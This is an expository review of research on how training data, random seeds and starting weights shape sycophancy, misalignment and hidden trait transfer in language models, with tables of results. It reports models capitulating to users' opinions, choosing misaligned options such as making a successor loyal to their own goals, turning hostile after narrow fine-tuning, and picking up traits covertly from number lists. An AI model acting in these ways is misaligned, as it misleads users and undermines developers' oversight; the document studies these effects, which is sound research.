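The effect of architecture on flattery or honesty matters little if ordinary changes to the training data have effects ten times as large. It is also hard to detect when two runs of the same recipe with different seeds differ by as much. Researchers have measured both sources of variation, mostly in transformers.

### Sycophancy from stage to stage

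Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three models whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. SycEval measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when a user disputes its answer to a mathematical or medical question. The Perez test measures how often the model agrees with an opinion the user has stated, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures flattery in personal advice, such as accepting a questionable premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

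| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
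| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Between the base model and the end of training on example answers, ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points, while SycEval scores fell by 8 to 18. Olmo 3's largest increase on the Perez test, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning after the preference stage. A model can therefore become more flattering by one measure and less so by another, and an architecture comparison on one of these tests might not predict the result on the others.

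Each stage has its own training objective and length as well as its own data, so the differences between columns are not due to data alone. To look at the data more directly, Yang and colleagues computed a steering vector for sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly samples from each dataset activated it. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. Training also included 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples, which the researchers take as further evidence that sycophancy comes mainly from the example answers.

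The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence. Olmo 3's preference stage was short, but it changed several of the model's test scores considerably. In all three model families, the preferred answers also activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones, so preference training pushes towards sycophancy to some extent. The method worked least well on Olmo 3, where adding the direction raised a judge's sycophancy rating by 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 26.5 for SmolLM3. Retraining a model without the high-scoring datasets would be a better test.

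### The same average on different questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 models through training. Each trial presents a short moral account, such as someone baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The measure of capitulation is

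rate of changed verdicts after the opposing opinion − rate after the neutral remark

The rate at which a model changes its answer after a neutral remark has to be subtracted to isolate the effect of an opposing opinion. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model changed the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, and an opposing opinion added 24 points. The effect of the opposing opinion rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the data began to include instructions. Post-training then lowered the effect in the version that answers directly and raised it in the version that reasons at length, by about 15 points or less in each case. The timing suggests that the instruction data caused the jump, but other parts of the recipe changed at the same stage.

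Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and another developer's Hermes 3 share a base model, but they yielded to opposing opinions on different questions. In the peanut case, the opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

Huang and Cai consider an auditor who can examine only a fifth of the questions and wants those on which a model is most sensitive to pressure. For Tülu 3 70B, a list based on the model's own preference-stage checkpoint was 90% correct. A list based on a different model with the same base was 50% correct, compared with 20% for random selection.

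Two architectures could have equal sycophancy scores and still give sycophantic answers to different users. Checking this would require comparing their answers question by question, as CAPA does for mistakes, and measuring a baseline from repeated training runs. Huang and Cai's error bars cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so chance in training could explain part of the difference between sibling models.

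### Changing one per cent of the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four transformers that differed only in their training data about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained on 50 billion. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

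The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions and held out the rest. They wrote nearly 3,000 documents of each type for each question they used. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

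| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% may be partly due to recall, since those models were trained on thousands of documents about each scenario. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is better evidence that the documents changed the models' general predictions of how an AI assistant behaves. Stories of badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, which disappeared on the held-out questions.

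Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 data. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the unchanged one, so the direction of an effect in a base model may not persist after post-training.

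Each variant had only one training run, and the error bars cover only variation in prompt wording. A 6-point difference could be chance, but a 34-point difference is very unlikely to be. The test also measures which option a small model selects, which may be a poor guide to what a more capable system would do on real tasks.

The experiment supports Betker's view that data shape behaviour, and it makes matched comparisons harder to run. Adding the favourable documents only in the final billion tokens of training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. The Olmo pair and IBM's largest Granite pair each differ in some of their pretraining data, so a small amount of text about AI could cause a safety difference within either pair.

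### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning data on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a safety-trained model fine-tuned to write insecure code could start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how much emergent misalignment depends on the data, the training procedure and the model. They fine-tuned models including Qwen2.5-32B on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became on general questions. With the financial advice, changing the learning-rate schedule made no meaningful difference to alignment once the researchers accounted for training loss.

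Other language models wrote some of these collections and may have left hidden traces of their own traits in the text. The researchers therefore also used human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to the same questions, though the upvoted answers also caused some.

The narrow fine-tuning data pushed the model in a harmful direction, but how far it moved on a given question also depended partly on what it had learned before. Harmlessness scores on individual questions ranged from 73 to 99, and activations recorded before the fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Tice and colleagues found that including stories about well-behaved AI in pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment.

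Anyone who repeats the experiment with a transformer and a hybrid should compare them at equal training loss as well as at equal step counts. With step counts alone, an architecture that learns the insecure code faster would look more prone to misalignment only because it had learned more of that code.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the classic demonstration of seed effects in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

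On new MNLI questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, so they would usually be treated as equivalent in machine learning.

The researchers then tested the 100 copies on HANS, which detects reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2% (guessing would give 50%). Across the wider category of misleading word overlap, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

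McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data don't strongly favour any one of several solutions, so small chance differences decide which one a network finds. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies using syntax and those using the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-loss regions with higher loss between them. Further training on the same data therefore might not bring the two groups together.

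This is a direct problem for the claim that the dataset is the model, because the dataset, architecture and pretrained weights were all the same. Using a larger model does not always remove the variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and found more variation in the larger one. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for luck in the choice of test questions reduced these figures to 0.21 and 2.08. The larger model is known for unstable fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that variation generally grows with size.

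The correction also shows that seeds can appear to matter when they don't. Almost all of the smaller BERT's variation between runs came from the limited number of test questions. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another set.

Jailbreaks and unusual requests probably resemble HANS more than MNLI, because they differ from the training examples. If so, seed noise could be much larger for safety tests than for standard benchmarks. If the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of 14 points. Measuring an architecture effect with a standard error of 2.5 points would then take 32 runs of each architecture. Repeating only the post-training would take much less compute than repeating pretraining,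 but it would miss any variation from pretraining.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

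The explanation is that two copies of a network share the same connections between unrelated outputs. Suppose that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On unrelated inputs, its outputs change by about J d, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the original weights then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Apart from the learning rate, that step is

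s = Jᵀ J d, so d · s = ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The student's step s therefore never points away from the teacher's change d, whatever the inputs are. As long as the steps are small, if d improved the teacher's fit to the trait, s will improve the student's fit or leave it unchanged.

For example, take a network with two weights that start at zero, whose output is the sum of each weight times an input. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.1), so its output is 0.2 on a question about owls, which it represents as (1, 1). On an unrelated input of (1, 0), the teacher's output is 0.1. A student that learns to match this moves its weights to (0.1, 0), which raises its output on the owl question to 0.1, so it acquires half the trait without seeing the question. But another network might represent the owl question as (−1, 1). The same step would lower its output by 0.1, so the guarantee does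 not extend to students with different starting weights.

The proof covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over a whole training run, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave each network three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

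The training steps pointed only slightly towards the trait, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. Accuracy also varied by chance, from 26% to 76% across 100 seeds.

### Is the starting model just earlier data?

Subliminal learning contradicts the strict claim that training data alone determines behaviour, because the same list of numbers can make one student model prefer owls and leave another unchanged. A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that a base model is itself the product of pretraining text, so two students with different bases have trained on different data. If that explains the result, two base models pretrained on the same text from different random weights should respond alike to the same numbers.

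In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran experiments that can test this reply. They used small Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, and 1-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on various datasets. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated, while control students trained on numbers from unmodified models. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases.

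| Family | What differs between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Both | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Nothing | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Both | 37% | 2.5 |

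The third row is the most important. These Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, yet the median increase fell from 35.3 points to 1.9. The starting weights therefore changed how the models responded to later training, so the reply fails for Pythia.

For OLMo, sharing the text collection preserved slightly more of the effect than sharing the starting weights, so earlier data do influence what a model picks up later. But even with the text shared, the median increase was only about a third as large as in identical models.

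Some transfer occurred in every row, so the student does not strictly need the teacher's starting weights, and subliminal learning is less of an exception than it first appeared. This may be partly because some of the signal is in the numbers themselves. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, identical Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the effect, and OLMo models kept 5% to 36%.

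PolyPythia, a public set of Pythia models, includes variants that were supposed to differ in starting weights, but the researchers found that they did not. The researchers had to train two new models for this comparison, so the third row depends on very few base models. Any earlier study that used the faulty variants to isolate the effect of starting weights did not measure that effect.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides further evidence against the reply. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared made subliminal learning substantially stronger, though the noise itself hardly changed the model's preferences. The noise didn't come from any dataset, so earlier data cannot account for the increase.

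### How fragile the effect is

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

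Tang and colleagues nevertheless observed subliminal learning in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not always necessary. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer is therefore unlikely to see effects as large as those in the table by accident. Even a fragile effect, though, is a counterexample to the claim that only the dataset matters.

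In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why traits transfer poorly between different models. They found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Some of the vector's effects depend on its meaning and others are specific to one model's weights, and number lists mostly carry the model-specific effects. In their tests, a vector from OLMo made numbers generated by Qwen harder to predict.

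Much more transfers when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of just its chosen numbers. Tang and colleagues had students generate their own text, as in reinforcement learning, and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities on it. A preference for bears then transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But these data are more related to the trait than they seem, because they include probabilities for animal names. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding the names greatly reduced the transfer.

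Tang and colleagues also report transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which they describe as different architectures, although both are transformers. In the 14% of runs that beat every control, the median increase was 2.5 points. A Mamba student could not share a transformer teacher's starting weights either, because its layers have different shapes. By the gradient argument, it should pick up less from the teacher's numbers than a copy of the teacher would.

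This could bias a matched comparison of post-training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a transformer, has this teacher write example answers, and trains both the original transformer and a hybrid on them. Only the transformer student starts from the teacher's base model, so it may pick up traits that the hybrid doesn't, and the difference would look like an effect of architecture. Using answers written by people, or by a model unrelated to either student, would largely avoid this.
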